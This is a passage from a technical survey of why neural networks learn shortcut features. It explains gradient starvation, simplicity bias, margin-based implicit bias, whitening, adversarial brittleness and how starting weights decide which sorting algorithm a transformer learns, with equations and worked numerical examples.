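The term "gradient starvation" comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, who studied features that differ in frequency. In their model, every example of a class has one feature, and a fraction $\lambda$ of them also has a second. Neither feature ever appears in the other class. Writing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the strength of the network's response to the common and the rare feature, and $z$ for a positive output weight, they derive

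$$\beta' = \frac{\lambda z}{1 + e^{z(\alpha + \beta)}}$$

for the rate at which the response to the rare feature grows. The common feature's $\alpha$ is in the denominator, so learning the common feature slows the learning of the rare one. If 10% of the examples have the rare feature and training stops when the network is 99.99% confident on every example of the class, its confidence on an input with the rare feature alone is at most 72%. The proof relies on strong assumptions about the data and the starting weights.

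They also tested the idea on photographs, brightening every picture of a dog and darkening every picture of a cat. A standard network scored 100% on new images altered the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. But brightness is probably also the simplest cue in those images, so the first view would predict the same failure.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, used a task in which the shortcut appears only after a small change to the data. Two classes of points form interlocking crescents in a plane, and separating them requires a curved boundary that depends on both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, leaving a gap of 0.1 between the classes so that a straight line could separate them. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary for the original points, but for the shifted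 points it separated the classes by horizontal position alone, with a boundary very close to some of the points.

A penalty on large outputs, which the researchers call spectral decoupling, brought back the curved boundary. Training for longer didn't, and neither did weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training), batch normalisation (rescaling the network's internal values), or a different optimiser, architecture or coordinate system.

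They also gave a formal definition. Each feature $i$ has a strength $s_i$, which depends on the data and the network, and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that making feature $i$ stronger weakens the final response to feature $j$. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength that partly overlap in the training examples, when the network is wide enough to behave almost like a linear model.

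This result supports the second view less than it seems to. It shows that a strong feature can suppress a weak one, but not that it does so by being learned first. The definition compares networks at the end of training, and the proof includes weight decay. With weight decay, a linear model has a single best solution, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point, whatever order it learns the features in.

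### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how completely a simple feature can keep a network from learning others. They built inputs from separate coordinates, each of which could predict the label by itself. They counted a feature as simpler if its decision boundary needed fewer straight pieces. In the simple coordinate, one class was on the left and the other on the right, so a single cut separated them. In a complex coordinate, the classes alternated in five or seven slabs, so separating them took four or six cuts.

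Shuffling one set of coordinates across the test examples, while leaving the rest alone, shows what a trained network relied on. Performance is scored from 0.5 for chance to 1.0 for a perfect ranking of the two classes. Shuffling the simple coordinate reduced the score to 0.5, while shuffling all the complex ones at once left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the distribution of the networks' raw outputs. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units when there were 249 complex coordinates and one simple one.

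When the researchers removed the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same amount of data reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so the complex coordinates were learnable. Networks whose outputs ignored the complex coordinates may still have encoded them internally.

The researchers found the same pattern in images made by stacking a handwritten digit on a photograph. A zero was always paired with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers scored 100% by using the digit and ignoring the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell cars from trucks.

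Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple coordinate and one three-slab coordinate. After a few steps of training, the network classifies almost all new examples correctly, while its weights on the slab coordinate have barely moved. The proof uses the hinge loss, whose gradient is exactly zero once the margin exceeds a fixed value, so examples past that margin stop contributing to the slab weights' gradient entirely rather than gradually.

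Another of their experiments is harder to explain by starvation alone. They added noise to the simple coordinate so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, while each of the seven-slab coordinates still predicted all of them. Networks of six sizes scored 94% to 95% on new examples, but fell to chance when the simple coordinate was shuffled. Searching over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay didn't help. The training examples that the simple feature couldn't explain should have kept producing large gradients. But the networks scored 98.4% to 99.9% on the training data, so they had probably memorised most of these exceptions instead of learning the slabs. A network can learn the robust feature from examples the shortcut gets wrong, but only if memorising them isn't easier.

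### Availability and predictivity

In the cases so far, the preferred feature was larger, more frequent or simpler than its rivals. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) group such advantages under the term availability, which is how easily a given network can extract and use a feature. They distinguish it from predictivity, which is how often the feature indicates the right label in the training data. They point out that the strength $s_i$ in the definition of gradient starvation combines availability and predictivity.

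Hermann and colleagues build on a 2020 study in which Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks usually came to represent one feature more strongly, typically the one a linear classifier could more easily decode from the untrained network. So a feature's availability depends on the network's state before training as well as on the image.

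In the 2023 study, the researchers generated each input from two hidden numbers so that they could vary the two properties separately. The robust number gave the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut number was no more reliable, but the researchers could multiply it by a constant before mixing both numbers into a list of 100 values. Because both numbers carry information about the label, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. The researchers therefore measured how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than an ideal classifier would.

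When the two numbers were equally reliable, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less reliable. When the shortcut was 85% reliable and had 64 times the robust number's scale, networks showed a clear bias toward it, and the bias was stronger in networks with more layers.

Networks without a nonlinear activation function showed little of this bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The linear network in the worked example did rely on colour almost completely, but there colour always predicted the correct label, so the gradient faded before shape could catch up. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature is wrong at least 10% of the time, and the resulting errors keep producing gradients until the weights reach their best values. In a linear network, making a feature ten times larger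 makes its best weight ten times smaller, so its influence on the output doesn't change. Starvation can explain the preference in the worked example, but not why nonlinear networks keep one when errors remain.

The same bias appeared in images. In one test, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape predicted the label. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied more on the colour of the larger shape. When the size difference was large enough, it did so even if that colour predicted the label less reliably than the other.

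Backgrounds also cover many pixels, and Hermann and colleagues tested their influence using Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. They kept the bird's own reliability at 99% and varied how often the background matched the bird. As the background became more reliable, ResNet-18 got worse at classifying birds on the wrong background, much more so than an ideal classifier. The researchers then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour. Each change improved accuracy on the mismatched images, which is good evidence that availability matters in realistic images too.

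### Why networks learn some features faster

The neural tangent kernel gives a way to calculate how fast a network will learn a feature. When gradient descent corrects the output for one image, it also changes the outputs for other images, because all of them depend on the same weights. The kernel measures how much a correction on image $x'$ affects the output for image $x$:

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x) \cdot \nabla_w f(x')$$

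The gradient $\nabla_w f(x)$ lists how much the output for $x$ changes with each weight. In the worked example, it consists of the two input numbers, so the kernel is $10 \times 10 + 1 \times 1 = 101$ between two red squares and $10 \times 10 - 1 \times 1 = 99$ between a red square and a red triangle. A correction that raises the output for red squares raises the output for red triangles 99/101 as much, so the red triangle reaches 4.90 when the red square reaches 5.

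For a whole training set, the kernel is a table with an entry for every pair of images. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the images that a training step strengthens or weakens without changing their form. One such pattern might be "high for red images and low for blue ones". Each pattern has an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which sets its speed. If the loss is the squared error and the kernel stays fixed, the part of the error that matches pattern $i$ shrinks as

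$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is time. Suppose colour and shape vary independently, the correct output depends on both, and their eigenvalues are 100 and 1. When 1% of the colour error remains, about 95% of the shape error does too. The kernel stays nearly fixed in extremely wide networks but changes during training in ordinary ones, so for those the formula is an approximation.

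In this formula, the network learns each pattern at its own rate, so it eventually learns shape even if it does so slowly. But if colour and shape agree on every training image, they form a single pattern on those images. Once the network has fitted that pattern, no error remains that learning shape could reduce, whichever loss the network uses.

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to prove that networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) are biased towards more available features, while linear networks are not. They approximated the ReLU kernel with a simpler formula and assumed that the examples of each class lie close together. The proof establishes the direction of the bias, but not its size in practice.

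### When most of the data carry the shortcut

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, published in February, question the assumption that examples lie close together, because real images vary a great deal within a class. They studied linear networks on data that form clusters, with the shortcut present in the largest ones. When the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the direction towards the centre of cluster $k$ has the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, and the trained network gives it a weight of size $|w_k|$:

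$$\lambda_k = s + \pi_k \|\mu_k\|^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \|\mu_k\|}{s + \pi_k \|\mu_k\|^2}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\|\mu_k\|$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $s$ is the average variance within clusters. Larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns their directions faster.

If two clusters have centres at distance 1, and one has 90% of the data and the other 10%, their weights after training depend on the variance. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.99 and 0.91, so the network treats the clusters almost equally. If the variance is 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, and the larger cluster counts about five times as much. This imbalance would nearly disappear under the assumption that Lim and colleagues criticise.

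These weights give the lowest squared error that a linear network can reach on such data, regardless of the path training took. Ignoring the shortcut would raise the loss, so in this case the network's use of it needs no special explanation. The result connects fast learning with lasting influence but doesn't show that one causes the other.

Lim and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that networks use shortcuts because cross-entropy rewards ever larger margins. They analysed spectral decoupling, which discourages large margins by penalising large outputs. As the penalty becomes very strong, the balance between features in a linear network approaches the one that squared error gives, which still favours the shortcut. If the network is already trained with squared error, the penalty doesn't change the balance at all. A small nonlinear network classifying four clusters of points behaved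 the same way. So the preference for the shortcut can persist when margins are limited. But the penalty did move the boundary of the network trained with cross-entropy, so margins may still be part of the cause.

Lim and colleagues measured how closely labels for real images matched the kernel's top eigenfunctions. In a pretrained ResNet-18, labels based on the shortcut matched them better than the true labels did, both on Waterbirds and on celebrity photographs. However, the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so those labels would be expected to agree better with what the network did. In a cleaner test, they used handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner and found that enlarging the patch from 1 to 49 pixels increased the match for the shortcut labels. They acknowledge that moving a cluster's centre further out raises its eigenvalue but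 can lower its weight, so the feature a network learns fastest won't always have the most influence at the end.

### Training images as players in a game

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, May 2026) describes the order of learning as a competition between training images. Li, Gai and Zhang assume that a network soon forms two separate subnetworks, one for the shortcut and one for the robust feature. An image's strategy is the direction in which its gradient pushes the weights, and each strategy mainly trains one of the subnetworks. The image's payoff is how much its own loss falls after an update. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and occasionally an image switches strategy at random.

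Payoffs depend on how far training has gone. The table gives them, up to a common scale factor, for a network whose shortcut subnetwork starts at strength 0.4 and whose robust one starts at 0.02, as in one of the paper's simulations. It also assumes an interference of 0.5 between the subnetworks, a value chosen here for illustration.

| Image's strategy | Update trains the robust subnetwork | Update trains the shortcut subnetwork |
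|---|---|---|
| Robust | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| Shortcut | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The payoff is highest for every image when all of them follow the robust strategy, because the shortcut has already removed much of the error it can remove. But the robust strategy is risky when few images follow it. In full-batch training, where each step averages the gradients of the whole training set, the robust strategy has the higher payoff only when more than 57% of the images already follow it. Li and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, full-batch training ends with almost every image following the shortcut strategy.

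Small random batches give the robust strategy a better chance, because some happen to contain mostly images with that strategy, and the update then helps those images. At the extreme of one image per batch, every update follows that image's strategy, so the payoffs are 1.18 for the robust strategy and 0.59 for the shortcut. Li and colleagues prove that the robust strategy then takes over in a large enough training set, as long as its best payoff stays above the shortcut's.

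One experiment compared full-batch training with training in batches of 128 on coloured handwritten digits, where the colour matched the label 90% of the time. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly. The images' gradients still clustered by colour after full-batch training, but by digit after training in batches of 128. Accuracy on new images was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with the smaller batches. Those images came from the same source as the training data, so the one-point difference is weak evidence about the shortcut. The difference in the gradients is better evidence, but it comes from one small task.

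The experiments by Shah and colleagues are evidence against the claim that small batches generally favour the robust feature. Their networks trained on mini-batches and relied entirely on the simple coordinate, even when it was less predictive and the researchers searched over batch sizes. This result is consistent with Li and colleagues' account. They expect the shortcut to be hard to undo if the network strengthens it a great deal early in training, and they expect the robust strategy's advantage to shrink as the network fits noise in individual images. Shah and colleagues' networks seem to have memorised the exceptions, which would also have shrunk that advantage.

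## Third view: the loss function rewards large margins at low weight norm

The third view explains shortcuts by what the weights would approach if training continued forever, rather than by which feature the network learns first. Gradient descent keeps changing the weights after the network labels every training example correctly. With the cross-entropy loss, they drift towards the same proportions as the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Using a shortcut can let the network reach that margin with smaller weights.

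### Why training drifts towards small weights

Training data is linearly separable if a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, can label every example correctly. The loss on an example approaches zero as its margin $m$ grows, but never reaches it. Once the classifier labels every example correctly, doubling all the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing. Scaling all the weights together doesn't change the labels, so the trained classifier's labels depend only on the proportions the weights approach.

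When margins are large, an example's pull on the weights is about $e^{-m}$, so an example with a margin of 5 pulls about 150 times as hard as one with a margin of 10. As the weights grow, the gaps between margins grow too, until almost all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins. Training keeps raising those, and the proportions approach the ones that make the smallest margin as large as possible for weights of a given size. Soudry and colleagues proved this in 2018. The same proportions solve

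$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w^\top x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

where the label $y_i$ is 1 or −1 and $\|w\|^2$, the squared norm, is the sum of the squared weights. The solution is the max-margin classifier. The bias towards it is implicit, because the loss contains no penalty on large weights.

In the earlier example with red squares and blue triangles, the colour number was ±10 and the shape number ±1. Colour alone gives a margin of 1 with a weight of 0.1 and a squared norm of 0.01, while shape alone needs a weight of 1. The combination that reaches this margin with the lowest norm gives colour 100 times as much influence as shape, the same ratio that gradient descent produced when it started from zero.

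The second and third views differ about a network that learned shape first. When shape already gives a margin of 5, the network still labels the red triangle by its shape after another 1.5 units of training. But the small remaining gradient strengthens colour faster than shape, and after about 240 units the network labels the red triangle by its colour. In a linear model, the order of learning affects only how long the network takes to reach its final answer.

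The delay can be very long. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) proves that, for a network with two ReLU units and two training points, the boundary's distance from its final position shrinks only as $1/\ln t$ from almost any starting point, where $t$ is the number of steps. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion. The final boundary in this network is the most robust one, midway between the two points, so stopping early leaves it less robust than further training would.

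The argument also needs separable data, so it doesn't apply to Hermann and colleagues' linear networks, which couldn't label every example correctly.

### Exceptions and irrelevant detail

So far, colour has always predicted the label correctly. Suppose the training set also contains a red triangle labelled B. The ordinary examples require $w_s + 10w_c \ge 1$, and the exception requires $w_s - 10w_c \ge 1$. Adding the two constraints gives $w_s \ge 1$. The minimum-norm solution is then $w_s = 1$ and $w_c = 0$, so one exception is enough to make the max-margin classifier ignore colour.

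Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that this conclusion, which Ahuja and colleagues had also reached, assumes inputs with no irrelevant detail. Real images have plenty, and a classifier can use it to memorise the exceptions. Puli and colleagues therefore built a task with three kinds of input:

$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,], \qquad z = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } \rho \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-\rho \end{cases}$$

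The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in a fraction $\rho$ of cases and is scaled up by a factor $B$. The second is the robust feature, which always equals the label. The remaining $d-2$ inputs, $\delta$, are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, where $d$ is the total number of inputs.

They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, then tested it on data with $\rho = 0.1$, where the shortcut is usually wrong. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier got every training example right, with a loss around $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It scored about 90% on new examples where the shortcut was right, but only about 30% on new exceptions. It had learned the shortcut and used the noise to memorise the training exceptions. The same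 failure occurred with a penalty on large weights and in neural networks.

Other researchers had blamed shortcuts on networks with more weights than training examples. Here there were 300 weights and 1,000 examples.

### What each solution costs

A version of the task with 3,000 dimensions and only 10 exceptions among the 1,000 examples shows why memorising can require little weight norm. Using the robust feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the squared norm is 1.

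A shortcut weight of 0.1 gives the 990 ordinary examples a margin of 1 and adds 0.01 to the squared weight norm. On the ten exceptions the shortcut contributes −1, so the noise has to contribute 2 to reach a margin of 1. Each exception has its own list of random numbers, with a squared length of about 3,000. Adding that list to the noise weights, multiplied by the label and by 2/3,000, raises the exception's margin by 2 and the squared norm by 4/3,000. Random lists this long are almost at right angles to each other, so fitting one exception barely changes the margins of the others, and memorising all ten adds about 0.013 to the squared norm.

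The noise weights also shift the ordinary examples' margins slightly at random. To keep the unluckiest of the 990 at a margin of 1, the shortcut has to contribute about 1.46, and each exception then needs 2.46 from the noise. The squared norm comes to

$$\left(\frac{1.46}{10}\right)^2 + 10 \times \frac{2.46^2}{3{,}000} \approx 0.021 + 0.020 \approx 0.04$$

which is about one twenty-fifth of what the robust feature alone costs.

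This comparison leaves out mixtures. A classifier that relied mainly on the robust feature, with a little help from the shortcut and the noise, might be cheaper than either. Puli and colleagues' first theorem does cover mixtures. It says that there are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, for $n$ training examples with $k$ exceptions, if

$$n > N_0, \qquad 0 < k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1 k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k}$$

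then with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$ the max-margin classifier has

$$B w_z > w_y$$

where $w_z$ and $w_y$ are the weights on the shortcut and the robust feature. In words, if exceptions are rare, there is enough noise to memorise them and the shortcut is large enough, the shortcut influences the output more than the robust feature does. Such a classifier gets at most half of new exceptions right, because the shortcut outweighs the robust feature and the memorised noise is no use on examples it has never seen.

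The proof compares two groups of classifiers. For those that lean on the shortcut, it builds one much like the classifier above and calculates its norm. For those that lean on the robust feature, it shows that none can have a norm that small. A simplified version of this second step works for the example with 3,000 dimensions. If every margin is at least 1, so is the average margin. The average is $w_y + 0.98\,B w_z$ plus whatever the noise weights contribute through the average noise list, whose squared length is about 3,000/1,000 = 3. If the shortcut contributes no more than the robust feature, so that $B w_z \le w_y$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

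$$1 \le \|w\|\sqrt{1.98^2 + 3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|w\|^2 \ge 0.14$$

Every mixture that leans on the robust feature therefore costs at least three times as much as the shortcut with memorised noise.

The theorem's own constants are far less favourable. With ten exceptions among 1,000 examples, it would apply only to inputs with hundreds of millions of dimensions. It also doesn't cover Puli and colleagues' experiment, which has about 100 exceptions and 300 dimensions. Memorising every exception there would take more weight norm than using the robust feature alone, so the max-margin classifier has to be a mixture. The experiment is the evidence that such a mixture can still rely on the shortcut.

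This account explains why the linear classifiers that Nagarajan and colleagues studied used the shortcut. Ignoring it would have required larger weights. The account also fits Shah and colleagues' networks, which probably memorised the exceptions to the simple feature.

The account also predicts that giving the exceptions more weight in the loss won't help if training continues long enough. Each exception already has to reach a margin of 1, and counting it ten times doesn't change that requirement. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) gives this as the reason upweighting or oversampling rare classes often has limited success in networks with more weights than examples. Discarding some of the ordinary examples, however, can change the solution because it removes their margin requirements.

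### Equal margins as a test

The max-margin problem sets a minimum for each margin but no maximum. In the task above, a classifier that uses only the robust feature gives every example the same margin, whereas the shortcut increases the margins of ordinary examples and reduces those of exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove in their second theorem that when there are fewer weights than examples, any linear classifier with equal margins on all examples uses only the robust feature. Requiring equal margins imposes one equation per example, so there are too few noise weights to cancel the shortcut's uneven effect.

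If uneven margins are the problem, a loss that discourages them should reduce reliance on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues designed several such losses, which they call margin control. Each falls as the margin grows up to some point and rises after it. One of them puts a damped margin into the usual loss:

$$\ell_{\text{damp}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-m\,(1-\sigma(m/T))}\right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

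The factor $1-\sigma(m/T)$ shrinks as the margin grows, so beyond a size set by $T$, a larger margin raises the loss. Another loss reverses the sign of any increase in the margin past a threshold. The other two penalize large outputs, one of them using the spectral decoupling penalty from *Gradient Starvation*. On the artificial task, linear classifiers trained with the damped loss reached nearly perfect test accuracy, and neural networks trained with margin control reached 100%.

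The researchers then tried three realistic tasks: Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the network must recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, it must recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is a network's accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut it handles worst. They also compared margin control with two methods that train one network to find likely exceptions and a second to correct for them. The table gives worst-group accuracy when none of the data had shortcut labels, including the data used to choose the training settings.

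| Task | Standard loss | Two-stage methods | Margin control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 57.5% | 53.3% and 67.8% | 70.3% to 76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 60.0% and 71.7% | 74.5% to 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.7% | 53.4% and 61.4% | 65.6% to 67.8% |

All four losses beat the standard loss on all three tasks, whether or not the researchers used shortcut labels to choose settings. When they did use these labels, the better two-stage method matched most of the four losses on CelebA and CivilComments.

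The third view predicts these results, but each is an average of only two runs, and the networks still misclassified at least a fifth of the worst group. The results also don't clearly distinguish the third view from the second, since Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed spectral decoupling as a remedy for gradient starvation. Puli and colleagues reply that the starvation proof relies on an assumption that fails on their artificial task, where the penalty works anyway. This is a fair objection to the proof, but starvation could still occur where the proof doesn't apply.

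Training settings can have a similar effect. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy under the standard loss varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. The best run used large values for both, and its loss stayed near 0.4 on ordinary examples and exceptions. Puli and colleagues suggest that the resulting instability kept the margins from growing. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also links large learning rates to robustness, but its analysis focuses on the gradients from exceptions that the network gets wrong.

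### Changing the inputs instead of the loss

Another way to test the third view is to keep the standard loss and make the shortcut more expensive. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show how a feature's cost depends on its variance, or how widely its values spread. If $v_k$ is the classifier's reliance on direction $k$ in the data, after adjusting for scale, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance in that direction, the squared norm is

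$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

If two directions in the input are equally predictive but one has 100 times the variance, the network can reach the same margin along that direction with a hundredth of the squared weight norm. An explicit penalty on large weights favours high-variance directions for the same reason.

Whitening rescales and rotates the data so that its features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The max-margin classifier on whitened data has the smallest average squared margin among classifiers whose margins are at least 1. Minimising this average penalises margins that are larger than necessary, which connects whitening to Puli and colleagues' argument for equal margins.

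Whitening removes a classifier's preference for high-variance features, whether or not they are shortcuts. Holstege and colleagues tested its effect by fitting a new linear classifier, with and without whitening, to the last hidden-layer activations of networks already trained on each task. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and also helped significantly on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another and the shortcut is negation words. The classifier still shifted to lower-variance directions on MultiNLI, so the shortcut probably wasn't among the high-variance ones.

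### When the low-norm network is easy to fool

In a linear classifier, an example's distance from the decision boundary is its margin divided by the norm of the weights, so a large margin at low norm keeps the boundary far from the training examples. This is not guaranteed in networks with hidden units, because their output can change sharply between nearby inputs.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the bias can then lead to networks that can be fooled by small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. This raises the same puzzle as shortcut learning, because a robust network fits the same training data, but it isn't shortcut learning in the usual sense, since no feature has stopped predicting the label.

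Their simplest example has $d$ training inputs, each with the value $\sqrt d$ in a different position and zeros elsewhere. Half have the label 1 and half −1. Suppose $d$ is 10,000, so each input has length 100. Two networks, each with one hidden ReLU unit per training input, both give every example a margin of exactly 1:

| | Robust network | Low-norm network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from a unit's own input | 0.02 | 0.01 |
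| Threshold the input must exceed | 1 | 0 |
| Squared norm of the hidden layer | 10,004 | 1 |
| Change that can flip a label | at least 50 | 2.8 |

The thresholds make the first network robust because they keep each unit inactive unless the input closely resembles that unit's training example. They also account for almost all of the network's norm. Without them, a small change to the input can activate all 5,000 units for the opposite label at once. Each unit shifts the output toward the wrong label by only 0.0004, but together they shift it by 2, from 1 to −1.

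The general theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained with the logistic or exponential loss by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). It assumes that

- training reaches a point where the network labels every training example correctly;
- all inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to each other;
- neither label is rare;
- the number of training examples $m$ is small, at most about $\sqrt d$ for inputs in random directions, or a fixed fraction of $d$ if they are even closer to right angles.

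Under these conditions, a change of size proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$ flips the predicted label of every training example, and the same change works for all of them, apart from its sign. A network that withstands changes of size proportional to $\sqrt d$ also exists. The proof relies on earlier work showing that gradient flow approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimum norm. Such a point needn't have the lowest norm overall, but Vardi and colleagues prove that all such points are vulnerable.

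In experiments, networks were trained on random inputs until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$. Even with many more training examples than the theorem allows, a single small change to the inputs flipped the predicted labels of at least 92% of the examples. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, later studied what such networks learn when two classes each contain several clusters, $K$ in total, whose centres have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. They argued that ReLU units learn the average direction of a whole class. The resulting classifier is accurate, but an input change of about $1/\sqrt K$ (0.1 for 100 clusters) can fool it. They expected that with a modified activation function, which responds less to inputs at an angle to a unit's weights, each unit would learn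 one cluster and the classifier would withstand changes of up to about 0.7 for any number of clusters. They proved these limits for classifiers written by hand, and used experiments and a partial analysis to support the claim that training finds such classifiers.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, then proved that gradient descent learns averages in a similar setting if the weights start small. They also proved that a network trained to predict the cluster, instead of only the class, learns the clusters separately and becomes robust. So a bias towards low norm doesn't always produce a brittle network. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, can also favour a circuit that generalises over one that memorises.

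### What the proofs leave open

All of these proofs concern linear classifiers or networks with one hidden layer. Puli and colleagues also assume that the shortcut has a large scale. If $B$ were 1 in the example with 3,000 dimensions, the weight-norm penalty would be more than 2 for the shortcut with memorised noise and lower for the robust feature alone. The third view explains why a network keeps using an available shortcut after training on exceptions, but not why the shortcut was more available.

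Equal margins are less of a guarantee of robustness in large networks. When a network has more weights than examples, the noise can even out the margins of a classifier that uses the shortcut, so many classifiers have equal margins but only some are robust. Margins also can't be the whole cause of the preference for a shortcut, since Lim and colleagues found in their kernel analysis that it can persist under a strong penalty on large outputs.

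The optimiser matters too, because it determines which measure of weight size training minimises. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the max-margin result to a family of optimisers, each with its own measure. Puli and colleagues cite proofs that Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, favours max-margin solutions much as gradient descent does. But coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favours a small sum of absolute weights over a small sum of squares. In the example with 3,000 dimensions, the sum of absolute weights is still 1 for the robust feature alone, but about 6 for the shortcut with memorised noise. The shortcut's sum is larger because it spreads the noise over thousands of tiny weights, which add very little to a sum of squares but much more to a sum of absolute values.

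## Fourth view: starting weights, architecture and earlier training decide

On the fourth view, which mechanism a network learns depends mainly on its random starting weights, its architecture and anything it learned before training on the task. In the linear models behind the third view, the starting weights affect how long training takes but not which classifier it approaches. That isn't guaranteed for networks with hidden layers, where two copies of the same network can learn different mechanisms if they start from different weights.

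A small calculation shows how a slight head start can become permanent. Suppose colour and shape always agree and both inputs are ±1, so neither feature is more available. In a linear network whose weights start at 0.013 for colour and 0.010 for shape, both weights grow at the same rate, and each feature contributes about 2.5 when the margin reaches 5. Now let the network multiply each input by a chain of three weights, with the colour weights all starting at 0.013 and the shape weights at 0.010. Each weight now grows in proportion to the product of the other two in its chain. If $r$ is the shared value of the weights in a chain and $g$ is the gradient on each image, then

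$$\frac{dr}{dt} = g\,r^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{r(0)} - \frac{1}{r(t)} = \int_0^t g\,ds$$

The integral is the same for both chains. When the margin reaches 5, colour contributes almost all of it and shape contributes 0.00008. Longer training doesn't help, because the colour weights would be infinite if the integral reached 1/0.013, or about 77. Each shape weight therefore stays below 1/(100 − 77), or about 0.043. If the starting values were swapped, the same network trained on the same data would label by shape.

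### Two ways to sort a list

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues found a split like this in transformers trained to sort numbers (*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, October 2026). In a transformer's attention layers, each position in a sequence takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. The network reads a list of different whole numbers and writes them out in increasing order. After writing 40, for example, it has to find the smallest number in the list above 40. One attention layer is enough for this, but the researchers gave the network two. They trained it on random lists of 16 numbers and varied only the random starting weights, keeping the order of the training data fixed.

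The trained networks sorted lists of 16 perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks kept their full accuracy and others fell to about zero, with almost none in between. Removing the first layer reduced every network's accuracy to zero. Some networks therefore have a one-stage solution that needs only the first layer, while the rest have a two-stage solution that needs both.

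Two-stage networks sorted lists longer than those in training almost perfectly, even when a list contained every number in the vocabulary, while one-stage networks failed. Correct performance on such sequences is called length generalisation. By this test, the one-stage solution is a shortcut because it works on lists like those in training but fails on longer ones that require the same rule.

A one-stage network attends mostly to the correct next number but also to some slightly larger ones. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers receive noticeable weight, and the researchers think later parts of the network pick the answer from among them. In a two-stage network, each layer attends to only about 1.5 numbers. The first layer seems to supply a rough upper limit for the next number, and the second searches between the current number and that limit. When the researchers forced the first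 layer to attend to a chosen number, the second layer's attention usually fell between the current number and the chosen one. At typical distances, the second layer focuses on the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

When the next number is only one higher, most two-stage networks can find it without the second attention layer, but they depend on that layer when the number is much higher.

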